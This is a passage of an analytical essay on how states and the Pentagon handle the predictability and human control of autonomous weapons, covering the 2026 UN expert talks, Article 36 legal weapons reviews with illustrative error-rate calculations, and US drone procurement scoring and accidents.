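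The four adjectives had returned by the group's last session, which began on August 31. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of machine-made transcripts, Ukraine's delegate supported keeping predictability and reliability, arguing that anyone in the chain of command "must necessarily be interested" in them, and called the clause "ordinary common sense". Mexico, Peru, Spain and Panama also backed the clause. Britain wanted "sufficiently" before "predictable", and Australia, France, Singapore and Japan wanted that word or "adequately".

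The qualifier is reasonable, since no weapon is perfectly predictable and even well-made shells land within a spread. But the draft set no standard for how much predictability was enough, and Singapore pointed out that the United Arab Emirates and others were still asking what standard would apply. Without one, each state would have decided for itself whether its weapons were predictable enough. The US department's phrase "sufficient confidence" likewise leaves that decision to the department.

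Some states also objected that these were technical terms, not concepts of humanitarian law. One delegate, speaking for Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, replied that the law depends on predictability even though it does not use the term. Commanders must weigh the civilian harm they expect from an attack against its military advantage, and they cannot do so if they cannot foresee what the weapon will do. The two institutions suggested putting the substance of the four terms in other paragraphs in case the clause failed. One of those paragraphs already prohibited weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate. They proposed that states keep operational logs to provide traceability.

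In den Bosch tried to save the clause with a revision on the session's second-to-last day, telling delegates that it held "great importance" for many of them, according to the United Nations transcript. But the group adopted its report by consensus the following night without any of the four terms. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, but does not specify who removed the terms. Austria later complained that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

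The deletions matter, but they remove less than they seem to. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the agreed measures still rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That is close to predictability in the ICRC's broad sense. The deleted terms included requirements that the machine itself perform reliably and that people can explain its outputs and reconstruct how it reached them. Testers can check those properties before anyone uses the weapon, which is much harder to do with a commander's understanding, especially from outside.

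### Control before launch and after it

Much of the argument in that last week was about word order. The draft had referred to "human judgment and control", and the chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead. Israel welcomed the change. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate feared that people would read the old phrase as requiring ongoing control over a weapon in operation. Israel believes people can exercise judgment through a system's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate the system. It also opposed wording that might require a person to decide whether each use was legal.

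Ireland proposed that people should remain able to act on their judgment the whole time an autonomous weapon is operating. Singapore's delegate objected that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds, and that constant control contradicts the idea of autonomy. Finland added that every weapon reaches a point after which no operator can call off the attack, and that the weapon's own software might be able to abort later than a person could.

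Norway answered that nobody was asking for constant control, but that if circumstances change and the law requires a new judgment, someone must be able to apply it to the weapon. Suppose the brigade learns, while the swarm is in flight, that several of the scattered tanks have taken cover in a village. On Norway's reading, the commander must be able to redirect the swarm or call it back. Planners could meet Israel's position by setting a limit before launch, such as an instruction to stay out of built-up areas, which would work if they had foreseen that tanks might take cover in a village.

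In the debate, Pakistan's delegate distinguished between care, which is a standard for how people behave, and capacity, which is what they are able to do. If the rule requires only care, a diligent commander has met it "whatever the system was capable of doing". Requiring capacity would mean that the weapon has to be built so that the commander can direct it.

States disagreed just as much about limits on the weapon's use. China's delegate wanted human control at the centre of the text and supported restoring the original word order, but called limits on the scale, duration and area of an operation "quite limiting" and wanted to keep only the reference to types of target. China therefore supported the principle more firmly than Israel did, but was less strict than most states about the measures that would put it into practice. Denmark was glad that the draft no longer mentioned a maximum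 number of engagements, but the ICRC, Norway and Nigeria wanted that reference restored. Norway argued that a weapon that needs fresh authorisation after a few attacks can't depart far from what its commander intended.

The US delegate considered three measures always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. The United States also found one phrase too weak, because it required only that people be able to limit a weapon's effects, not that they do so. But the US delegation wanted to require deactivation only "to the extent feasible", and only once the weapon "no longer serves the military purpose" it was activated for. That wording would not cover a swarm that hits tractors as well as tanks, because the swarm would still be serving its purpose. A separate US proposal might cover it, since it called for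 measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement where feasible.

The ICRC's delegate tried to make the measures easier to accept by telling the meeting that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, only control over its effects in a specific attack. The delegate also noted that the draft set no maximum area or duration. Canada, Australia, Israel and others still would accept the measures only as examples of what states might do, not as requirements in every case.

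### Weapons that change their own mission

Only one clause in the draft dealt directly with initiative. In the December version, a weapon could not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". By September, the clause allowed such a change only if a human had made or authorised it. For example, a swarm ordered to attack tanks inside a two-kilometre square could not widen the square by itself to chase tanks that escaped.

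The United Arab Emirates supported the clause. Belgium wanted to tighten it so that the human approving a weapon's request would have to be someone operating the system. Its delegate gave the hypothetical example of a weapon sending its request to an employee of the manufacturer, who then approves it.

The United States, China and Israel all objected. The US delegation said the clause posed practical and legal problems. China feared it would amount to constant human control and rule out reliable ways for people to authorise a weapon in advance. Israel argued that a system could lawfully update itself within technical and legal limits that people had already set, and proposed to forbid only changes that would violate humanitarian law.

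Israel's version would remove the commander's intent from the rule. In the tank example, a swarm that could not find the tanks might attack the enemy's fuel trucks instead. Fuel trucks that supply an army are usually lawful targets, so the switch could be legal even if the commander had wanted to capture them intact. None of the three delegations said it wanted weapons to improvise in this way, and each gave reasons with some merit. A ban on any significant change could stop a drone from taking a safer route or responding to a new kind of decoy, depending on how states read "mission parameters". Still, three of the world's most technically advanced militaries wanted to change or remove the clause that most plainly ruled out machine initiative.

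### The Review Conference of November 2026

In August the ICRC wrote in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the draft reflected "areas of convergence" among states. The experts' report then went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

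The conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers the technology. The parties instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that there was no "clear and immediate" mandate.

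No international rule specifically requires autonomous weapons to be predictable or controllable. The general law of armed conflict still applies to them, and states can set stricter rules for themselves.

| Force | Document | What it demands | Binding? | Initiative or speed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | JSP 936 (2024) and the 2022 AI policy | understanding, reliability, human involvement that suits the context | JSP 936 binds the ministry and the forces | speed, as a reason to do without live supervision |
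| NATO | AI strategy (2021, revised 2024) | six principles, including ability to disengage or deactivate | political commitment | speed of adoption, not of attack |
| India | Trustworthy AI framework (2024) | reliability, robustness, security, transparency | guidance | neither is a heading |
| China | UN paper (2022) and statements | human control; ability to suspend a weapon | no | not in the UN paper; PLA authors stress speed |
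| Russia | Concept (2022) and UN statements | human control, in a form each state chooses | no international obligation | neither, in the September 2026 statement |
| Israel | UN statements | control through design, limits and planning | no | would let weapons change their missions within the law |
| Ukraine | UN statements | predictability, reliability, realistic testing | no | neither; stresses military necessity |

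### What the shared vocabulary costs

A sceptic can explain most of this table without assuming that any force wants control. Russia endorses human control but says each state should decide what counts as control, so the endorsement commits it to little. China's proposed ban would apply to almost nothing, and several Western states would accept practical limits only as examples. There also seems to be no public case of Britain, a NATO ally or India rejecting a weapon because nobody could predict its behaviour or stop it.

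Delegations argued over the wording for a week, so they evidently expected even a non-binding text to have consequences, perhaps because it could become the basis of a treaty or because other states would quote it after a bad attack. Those that resisted the text may still want weapons with the properties it describes. Directive 3000.09 already requires American weapons to stay within their commanders' limits, yet the US delegation opposed an international clause with much the same aim. The simplest explanation is that the United States wants predictable weapons but also wants to be the only judge of whether it has them.

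Texts meant for domestic use are better evidence of a real military interest. JSP 936 makes named officials accountable for risks, and Chinese researchers have told colleagues that the PLA's AI may not be dependable. Ukraine's statement is harder to weigh. Ukraine supported the clause while fighting a war in which it might be expected to want as few restrictions as possible, and it appealed to the commander's self-interest as well as to humanitarian duty. But it also depends on European governments that favour new rules, so its support had diplomatic value.

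Armed forces seem most interested in being able to foresee a weapon's effects before launch. They seem less interested in being able to intervene afterwards, where speed and lost radio links give them a reason to want exceptions. These documents are much poorer evidence of how aggressive armed forces want the weapons to be. No government gains anything by telling a disarmament meeting that it wants a low engagement threshold, so we would expect no such statements whether or not armed forces wanted one.

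## What legal weapons reviews test

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law. Lawyers call this check a legal weapons review. The article does not mention predictability, but a reviewer must be able to foresee what a weapon will do to judge whether its use would be lawful. Most of the states that argued over the word "predictable" in Geneva had therefore already accepted a duty that depends on predictability.

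### Who has to review weapons, and who does

More than 170 states belong to the protocol. They must review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" during its "study, development, acquisition or adoption" and determine whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) explains that the review can be light while a ministry is only studying an idea, but should usually become more intensive once development begins. A government that buys a weapon abroad must do its own review rather than rely on the seller's. Each state must also apply all the international law that binds it, including human rights law, so the same weapon can pass in one country and fail in another. For example, a state that has joined the treaty against cluster munitions must reject weapons that a non-member may buy.

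Far fewer states seem to carry out this duty than have accepted it. Buchan cites a 2019 article in The Strategist, *Keeping up with conflict*, for a count of fewer than 20 countries known to review new weapons. The true number may be higher, since governments can review weapons without telling anyone.

Buchan knows of only two states outside the protocol that hold reviews, Israel and the United States. The US Department of Defense reviews weapons under its own policy. American diplomats have said they do not regard Article 36 as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Both countries still have good reasons to review weapons. Customary law forbids indiscriminate weapons, so a state that buys a weapon without reviewing it could break the law the first time it uses it. Israel has called reviews "the best instrument" for ensuring it uses only lawful means of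 warfare. Reviews also protect soldiers, who can be personally liable for war crimes.

Buchan argues that these states have a legal duty as well. The Geneva Conventions require their parties to "respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law, and a state can hardly do that without checking its weapons before it fields them. But this duty would be narrower than the one in Article 36, because it would not require states to review weapons during study or development, or to check them against other bodies of law. The American policy covers those earlier stages, but the department can choose to end it.

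### How a review proceeds

Article 36 does not prescribe a method, so a standing committee, a single official or a commander with a legal adviser can carry out the review. The law requires the reviewer to assess a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse, so the review of an autonomous weapon has to begin by defining normal use. A useful definition specifies which targets the weapon will attack, where and for how long it will search, what countermeasures it will face, and what its operator can see and stop. A narrow definition makes the weapon easier to approve, but the approval then covers fewer uses.

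The reviewer then gathers evidence about how the weapon behaves in those conditions. According to the ICRC, anyone who uses an autonomous weapon has to understand its sensors, the target profile that triggers an attack (such as the shape and heat of a type of vehicle), its likely errors, and how it reacts to enemy deception. A reviewer needs much the same information and mostly has to get it from engineers.

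Engineers may be unable to explain why a machine-learning system scores well in tests. Buchan warns that such a record may be "more luck than judgement". The training data may also omit conditions that the weapon will face in the field, and an enemy may disguise a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport. If the engineers cannot convince the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure, Buchan thinks the reviewer should restrict it, for example to defensive use, stable surroundings or direct human control. If those limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to reject the system.

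The reviewer then applies the legal tests, starting with treaties that ban particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, whatever their users intend. If no such ban applies, the reviewer asks whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. Predictability matters most in this test. If nobody can understand, predict or explain a weapon's output, the ICRC compares using it to "blind firing" and concludes that the weapon is unlawful in itself. A high test score would not make such a weapon lawful if the reviewer had no grounds for expecting the same score in war.

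The ICRC also thinks that complex swarms based on machine learning would probably fail this test, since commanders could predict their behaviour only as a set of probabilities. That argument seems too strong, because gunners also rely on probabilities to estimate where shells will land, and artillery is lawful. But test firings give a reliable estimate of how shells scatter, while a swarm's behaviour may depend on surroundings that no tester has reproduced. A reviewer should therefore worry less that a swarm's behaviour is probabilistic than that the probabilities are unknown.

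A weapon that passes review can still be hard to use lawfully. Commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. These judgments depend on the circumstances of each attack, so a reviewer cannot make them in advance and can only assess whether the weapon lets commanders make them.

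Autonomy makes all three judgments harder because the user does not choose the exact target, time or place. In the ICRC's view, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon must be satisfied that every strike it might make would be lawful, wherever and whenever it is active. This is close to impossible for a munition that searches a city for hours.

It is less clear how much of this work a machine may do. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes target selection as a process that narrows a pool of candidates in several stages. That suggests people could do much of the checking before launch, by choosing an area where only enemy vehicles remain. But the law also requires them to do everything feasible to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC says that an automatic shut-off does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions, and that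 a commander may sometimes have to choose a slower weapon because a person can still stop it. A review can therefore favour weapons that people can control as well as predict, although the "feasible" standard can still permit weapons that nobody can recall.

Few reviews need to end in a simple yes or no. Buchan gives the example of an uncrewed vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist of those conditions. Australia's guidance similarly allows reviewers to find a weapon generally lawful but subject to "employment considerations".

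### A loitering munition in the desert and in a town

Suppose that an army buys a loitering munition that searches for armoured vehicles. In desert tests, its recogniser reacts to 95 percent of armoured vehicles and, by mistake, to 2 percent of civilian ones. The reviewer defines normal use as open desert, where one vehicle in ten is civilian, and approves the weapon. (All of these numbers are illustrative.)

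Let c be the share of vehicles that are civilian, f the rate at which the recogniser reacts to civilian vehicles, and t the rate at which it reacts to armoured ones. If the munition meets vehicles at random, the probability that the one it attacks is civilian is

cf / (cf + (1 − c)t)

In the desert, this is (0.1 × 0.02) / (0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.95), or about 0.002. The table applies the same recogniser to other mixes of traffic.

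| Civilian share of vehicles | False alarms per 1,000 vehicles | Correct recognitions per 1,000 vehicles | Share of attacks that hit civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 855 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 10 | 475 | 2% |
| 90% | 18 | 95 | 16% |
| 98% | 19.6 | 19 | 51% |
| 99.5% | 19.9 | 4.75 | 81% |

In the desert, about one attack in 430 hits a civilian vehicle. In a town where 98 percent of the vehicles are civilian, slightly more than half of attacks do, even though the recogniser is equally accurate in both places. If the enemy's armour has already left, every attack is wrongful. If its errors are independent, such a munition is more likely than not to have attacked a civilian vehicle by the time it has examined 35 of them.

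The same problem affects the engagement threshold. If the army has set it at 0.9, a reaction from this recogniser meets it only while civilian vehicles make up less than about 84 percent of the traffic. Above that share, the weapon is much more aggressive than the one the army approved, even though its code is unchanged.

The error rate would probably change too. The desert tests may have included few buses, fire engines or construction machines, and none half hidden behind a wall. If the false alarm rate in the town rose to 6 percent, about three in four attacks would hit civilian vehicles.

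The reviewer could demand a better recogniser, but proving that it was good enough would take much more testing. In a town where 98 percent of the vehicles are civilian, keeping wrongful attacks to one attack in a hundred would require a false alarm rate of about one in 5,000. To be 95 percent confident of that rate, testers would have to show the recogniser about 15,000 civilian vehicles of the kinds found in the town without a single mistake. About 150 would be enough to establish the original 2 percent rate.

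The first review does not cover the town because it assumed a different mix of vehicles and relied on errors that testers measured in different conditions. It is less obvious whether Article 36 strictly requires a second review, since the munition itself has not changed. British policy, which Buchan quotes, calls for another review after any change in a system's "use or capability", and hunting in towns could also count as a new method of warfare.

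The commander would face a legal problem even without a second review. The ICRC describes a similar case, in which a weapon is set to attack troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, and calls this an indiscriminate attack. An isolated mistake is not necessarily a violation, but a commander who knows these figures could not plausibly call the result an accident. A second review could prohibit use in towns, or allow it only when an operator confirms each target. With operator confirmation, the munition would be semi-autonomous in towns, and its lawfulness would depend partly on how carefully the operator checked.

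### Updates and learning

A review assesses a weapon at a particular time, but engineers may update its software afterwards. Buchan argues that an existing weapon becomes "new" under Article 36 when it undergoes a material change. Modifying software that defends a state's own networks so that it pursues attackers into their networks would qualify, while making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. Australia's more demanding guidance extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole time in service.

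The ICRC requires a new review if machine learning or anything else changes how a weapon selects or engages targets. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by UN experts from December 2025, recommended a new review after changes with "a significant impact" on those functions or on the weapon's anticipated effects. These standards are close to Buchan's and have the same practical weakness, because someone has to test an update before anyone knows whether its effect is significant. If engineers retrain the munition's recogniser to detect targets under new camouflage, they may regard the update as maintenance, but a rise in the false alarm rate from 2 to 6 percent would make the weapon materially different.

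The reviewer could approve limits along with the weapon. Retrained versions could then enter service without a full review if they stayed below a set false alarm rate on a fixed collection of civilian vehicles. Reviewers of cyber weapons have already had to deal with code that keeps changing, and *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, draws on their work to suggest when a learning system should get a new review. Any such scheme needs testers who can keep up, and the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new commercial models would make that harder.

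A weapon that learns during an attack is harder to review, because nobody can examine the change before the weapon acts on it. The ICRC considers such weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature if they would use force in ways their users did not foresee. An army can avoid the problem by freezing the software before launch and retraining it afterwards on the data it recorded. The weapon is then somewhat less able to adapt to an enemy's new decoys, but it still resembles the one the army's lawyers examined.

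### Software that is not clearly a weapon

Article 36 also covers "means" of warfare, which lawyers commonly define as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. Navigation software needs no review under this definition. Buchan concludes that three Israeli systems used in Gaza do need review: Lavender, which marks people as suspected members of armed groups; Gospel, which identifies buildings and other structures as targets; and Where's Daddy?, which tracks people to their homes. People make the final decisions, but the software helps determine whom and what they consider attacking.

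The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems, but not other means of warfare. Whether American targeting software gets a legal review can therefore depend on whether it is an integral part of a weapon. The software in Israel's Iron Dome air defence is easy to count as part of the weapon, because one unbroken process runs from detecting a rocket to intercepting it. A program that sends ranked targets to several headquarters, which then choose among many weapons, is much easier to exclude from review.

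The definition that the UN experts adopted in September could bring more of this software under review. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its human operator. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. Read literally, the new wording could cover any networked sensor or program that could contribute to an autonomous attack, and states might then have to review it under Article 36. It is unclear whether the experts intended this.

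It would also be hard to put into practice. In a large network, the sensor that finds a target and the program that checks it may differ from one attack to the next, so a reviewer would not know in advance which combination to test. Testing each component separately would miss behaviour that emerges only when they work together. For example, a recogniser with a tolerable error rate may become dangerous when it feeds a program that treats its output as confirmed.

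### Secret reviews by the buyer

Sceptics doubt that reviews restrain anyone. Governments usually keep them secret, and Buchan acknowledges that this raises doubts about whether states perform them rigorously or at all. The reviewer typically works for the ministry that wants the weapon. There seems to be no public record of a review that stopped an autonomous weapon. Officials who can attach conditions to an approval can easily avoid refusing one.

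Defenders reply that a good review has most of its effect before there is a finished weapon to reject. A lawyer who joins a project at the study stage can insist on a time limit, a way to break off an attack or tests against civilian traffic while these are still cheap to add. An event note from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, describes procurement as the phase in which states conduct legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. Some states even check designs against law they expect in the future. Buchan says they do this because they don't want to pay for a weapon that a treaty may soon prohibit.

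This reply is plausible but hard to test. If reviews work by steering designs early, the public will see few refusals, but it would also see few if reviews were a formality. An early review can set a maximum false alarm rate, but someone must later check that the finished weapon meets it. SIPRI's *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (February 2026) examines how states are changing their procurement processes to adopt military AI faster. If reviewers lose time or test data as a result, they will have less evidence to judge by, and planned cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office could have the same effect.

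More openness would help to settle the matter, and governments could publish the kinds of conditions they impose without revealing a weapon's weaknesses. France has proposed exchanging information on national procedures, and the UN draft encouraged voluntary exchanges. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) calls for the draft's provisions on reviews and testing to be negotiated into a binding instrument. States disagree about what existing law requires of autonomous weapons, so two honest reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same munition. Partly because of that disagreement, the ICRC also regards reviews as essential but insufficient.

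### Aggressiveness within the law

Even a rigorous review would reveal little about how readily a lawful weapon attacks. Article 36 concerns legality, and Buchan notes that it does not require states to assess a weapon's efficiency, its ethics or the policy for using it. A reviewer checks whether the weapon would attack the wrong targets or cause excessive harm when attacking the right ones. Failing to attack a valid target does not count against a weapon, so one that never fired would pass. A weapon that attacked every enemy tank within a second of detecting it could also pass if it reliably recognised tanks and its users kept it away from civilians.

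The law affects the engagement threshold but does not give it a numerical value. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, so the law requires more caution when they have more time. A drone with an hour of fuel left can usually take another look, while a ship has only seconds to identify an incoming missile and may therefore engage at a high tempo.

A broader reading of the Martens Clause could restrict aggressiveness more directly. The clause, which Additional Protocol I repeats, protects people under "the principles of humanity" in cases that no treaty covers. Some lawyers read it as a separate standard that new weapons must meet, which could rule out machines that select people as targets. Buchan finds that state practice does not support this reading and would use the clause only to interpret other rules.

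Where's Daddy? helps an army attack people in their homes, where harm to families and neighbours is easy to foresee. A requirement that effects be foreseeable can therefore be of limited use. Buchan would have a reviewer require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack and make commanders consider waiting or using a smaller bomb. Those conditions could prevent unlawful attacks, but the army could still attack as often as the law allowed.

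Reviews discourage initiative more than aggressiveness, because each additional choice the machine can make adds to the effects that someone has to foresee. A swarm that may attack only tanks needs test data and a legal assessment for tanks. If it may also attack fuel trucks when it cannot find the tanks, the reviewer needs to know how well it distinguishes military fuel trucks from civilian ones and what an exploding truck would do to the surrounding street.

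## What purchase requirements and tests reward

Legal reviewers can stop an army from buying an unlawful weapon, but the army still has to choose among the lawful ones. It does so through tenders and test events, where companies learn which features are required and which only improve a product's rank. A pass-or-fail requirement, or gate, eliminates every product that lacks the feature. If a feature is only scored, a company can make up for a weakness by doing well elsewhere. A buyer can use either method to favor control over the machine, performance after the radio link fails, or lethality, speed and low cost.

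### The Drone Dominance Program

The Pentagon has published unusually detailed requirements for its Drone Dominance Program. The Department of War describes the program as a two-year, $1.1 billion effort to arm combat units with cheap drones that destroy themselves when they attack. Companies compete in test events called Gauntlets, where soldiers fly the drones through mock missions, and the highest-ranked companies get the largest orders. The tender for the second round, S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), covers long-range strikes and attacks inside buildings, trenches and tunnels.

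| | Pass or fail | Scored or preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Control | wireless command link; arming device that shows whether the warhead is safe or armed | low mental workload for the operator; ease of use; live video and flight data |
| Working without a link | indoor drones must enter a building amid city-like radio interference | performance under radio and satellite-navigation jamming; continuing after the link fails |
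| Lethality, speed and cost | 10 km range for long-range drones; warhead with safety approval or a waiver; 120 drones delivered on time, at a fixed price | strike accuracy; tempo; quick deployment; target recognition; several drones per operator |
| Supply chain | parts from permitted countries | more American parts; capacity to produce at scale |

The gate for the command link ensures that an operator can direct the drone while the link works. No gate requires the drone to call off an attack, stay inside a boundary, or behave in a specified way after losing contact. But S2MARTS lists software that lets a drone "continue its mission after the command link is severed" among the optional features that could set a product apart. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 restricted what a semi-autonomous drone could do after losing contact, but the department dropped that restriction in 2023.

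A scored feature can be worth millions of dollars to a company if it improves the company's ranking. A long-range drone costs $4,500. At least 60 percent of the drones in an order must come with a payload, which costs $3,250 whether it is a live warhead or a training version, and three-quarters of those payloads must be live. Each higher place in the ranking adds 1,000 drones to the order, worth about $6.5 million including payloads. The company in fifth place receives an order for 4,000 drones, worth about $26 million, while the company in sixth normally receives nothing. A company close to the cut-off therefore has a strong reason to have its engineers work on tempo or jamming rather than a geographic limit, unless it expects the soldiers to value one.

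But rewarding resistance to jamming doesn't always favour autonomy. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Beyond the Gauntlet*, a drone that trails an optical fibre won the first Gauntlet with 99.3 points. Radio jamming doesn't affect the fibre, so the operator can keep flying the drone until impact. In another Pentagon call, NSIN (2025) asks for systems that can guarantee two-way communication between operator and drone under jamming, and gives fibre, directional antennas and mesh networks as examples. These buyers want a weapon that works despite jamming, and a drone that stays under its operator's control can meet that demand as well as an autonomous one.

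In the long-range scenarios, operators have to identify enemy vehicles and command posts correctly, and strike accuracy counts heavily. But the government keeps its scoring method secret, so it is unclear how much hitting the wrong target lowers a company's score. Officials have mostly publicised performance. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that soldiers flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone in the second Gauntlet. All 11 types they tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 percent of the drones in the first Gauntlet had reached 10. The department then planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners.

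### Ranking drones by cost per effect

Larger strike drones compete on a simpler measure, the cost per "effect", which here means roughly a successful strike. In 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, called for ground-launched drones that work under jamming, with a strong preference for a range of at least 600 nautical miles. ExecutiveGov lists the price targets as less than $250,000 per drone at scale and less than $500,000 per effect. *Pentagon Offers Up to $500 Million for Cheap Long-Range Strike Drones* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a later challenge, worth up to $500 million, ranks entries by cost per effect.

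Suppose that cost per effect is the price of a drone, c, divided by the share of drones that hit a valid target, s. Drone A costs $200,000, hits a valid target 80 percent of the time and hits something else 20 percent of the time. Drone B costs $210,000 because it has a better recogniser and software that breaks off doubtful attacks. It hits a valid target 70 percent of the time, hits something else 2 percent of the time, and otherwise ditches harmlessly. (These figures are illustrative.) Then

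A: $200,000 / 0.8 = $250,000 per effect

B: $210,000 / 0.7 = $300,000 per effect

Drone A ranks higher, although it makes ten times as many wrongful attacks, because a wrongful attack and a harmless ditching both count as the same kind of failure. Suppose the buyer adds a charge W for each wrongful attack. If w is the share of drones that make one, the cost per effect becomes (c + wW)/s, and drone B ranks higher once W exceeds about $226,000, roughly the price of one drone.

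The measure also implies an engagement threshold. A one-way drone that is running out of fuel will be lost whether it attacks or not. If the measure adds no penalty for a wrongful attack, any chance of a valid hit improves the score, so the threshold W/(W + M) falls to zero. This encourages developers to build aggressive software even if nobody at the Pentagon has asked for it. Separate requirements could remove that incentive, and so could testing among many civilian vehicles, with disqualification for hitting one. Commanders can also set a higher threshold when they use the weapon, if the software allows it.

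### Combat aircraft, Replicator and software for swarms

The US Air Force wants uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside its crewed fighters. *USAF's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* (Host, 2026) puts the Air Force's request for fiscal year 2027 at about $1 billion. An Air Force graphic from May 2025 lists a combat radius of more than 700 nautical miles and a planned fleet of more than 1,000. The full requirements are classified, so outsiders can't tell which controls are mandatory. Air Force leaders have said that a person will authorise the use of weapons.

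The Air Force buys the aircraft and their mission software separately, using an architecture that the government owns. This makes the jets more steerable, since the service can replace software that behaves badly without replacing the airframe or waiting for its manufacturer. It can also make them less predictable unless testing keeps pace with software changes, because pilots may have to relearn how the aircraft behave after each change. Directive 3000.09 requires new tests after changes to an autonomous weapon, but rapid upgrades are one of the main attractions of buying this way.

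Replicator, which then deputy secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023, had simpler public targets. The department was to field several thousand expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline it had fielded hundreds. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that some systems were unreliable, expensive or slow to make, and that the department was short of software that could control different types of drone together. Hicks had promised to follow the department's policies on responsible AI, but the public could check only the number of systems and the date.

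The department has tried to fix the software problem. In November 2024, DIU chose companies to build resilient networks and programs that would let drones from different makers work as a team. In January 2026 it opened a $100 million contest for an "orchestrator", which turns a commander's plain-language instructions into orders for many drones. Bloomberg reported that the last phase would run from "launch to termination". An orchestrator could improve control, since one person can't steer fifty drones by hand. But "stop those trucks" could mean blocking the road or destroying the trucks, and the commander would need to know beforehand which one the software will order. To choose between them, the software would have to interpret the commander's intent, which is the kind of initiative that the directive withholds from weapons.

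### Drone boats and the accidents of 2025

DIU's first large call for drone boats, in January 2024, required boats that could cross hundreds of miles of contested water by themselves, loiter while watching for threats, and then sprint to intercept a vessel trying to evade them. A more recent DIU call requires a range of at least 200 nautical miles and a speed of at least 10 knots, and the best entries should greatly exceed both. Each boat should carry at least two aerial drones that can together strike a target and assess the damage. According to GovCon Wire, the motive is cost, because the US military now counters cheap boats and drones with ships and aircraft worth millions.

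Several Navy trials in 2025 failed badly. Reuters reported in August that one drone boat stalled during an exercise off California and, while officials were trying to fix its software, another hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks before the exercise, a third boat suddenly accelerated under tow and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. Reuters' sources blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software from other companies. Failures that arise from the way separate systems interact are an example of emergent behaviour.

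The Wall Street Journal reported on a May 2025 exercise in which more than a dozen boats running Anduril software rejected commands and went idle. Going idle was their fail-safe. This default is easy to predict, but it left boats drifting where other vessels could hit them. Sailors warned in a report of "extreme risk to force" and possible loss of life. A boat that stops can be as dangerous as one that keeps going, so a useful requirement must specify a safe state as well as the ability to stop.

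After the collision, DIU suspended a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which had supplied some of the control software. This is one of the few public cases of a buyer holding up payment because machines behaved unpredictably. The Navy kept buying drone boats, however. Because the trials endangered American sailors and equipment, the Pentagon's reaction is clearer evidence that it dislikes accidents than that it worries about wrongful attacks.

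### What silence about control means

Most of these calls contain far more about range and price than about stopping the machine. The department might be indifferent to control, or its buyers might assume other rules already cover it. Drone Dominance offers some support for both readings.

The competition relies on the warhead for much of its safety. In a separate contest for warhead makers, the Drone Dominance Program requires a visible sign that the warhead is safe or armed, a timer that keeps it safe until the drone is clear of its users, and arming by command. It also requires "mission termination or sterilization logic", where sterilising a warhead means making it permanently unable to explode. These requirements partly make up for the lack of an abort gate in the drone tender. Drone makers must use a warhead from that contest or another that meets its requirements. A board of explosives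 experts must also approve the warhead before the Gauntlet, unless the company has a waiver.

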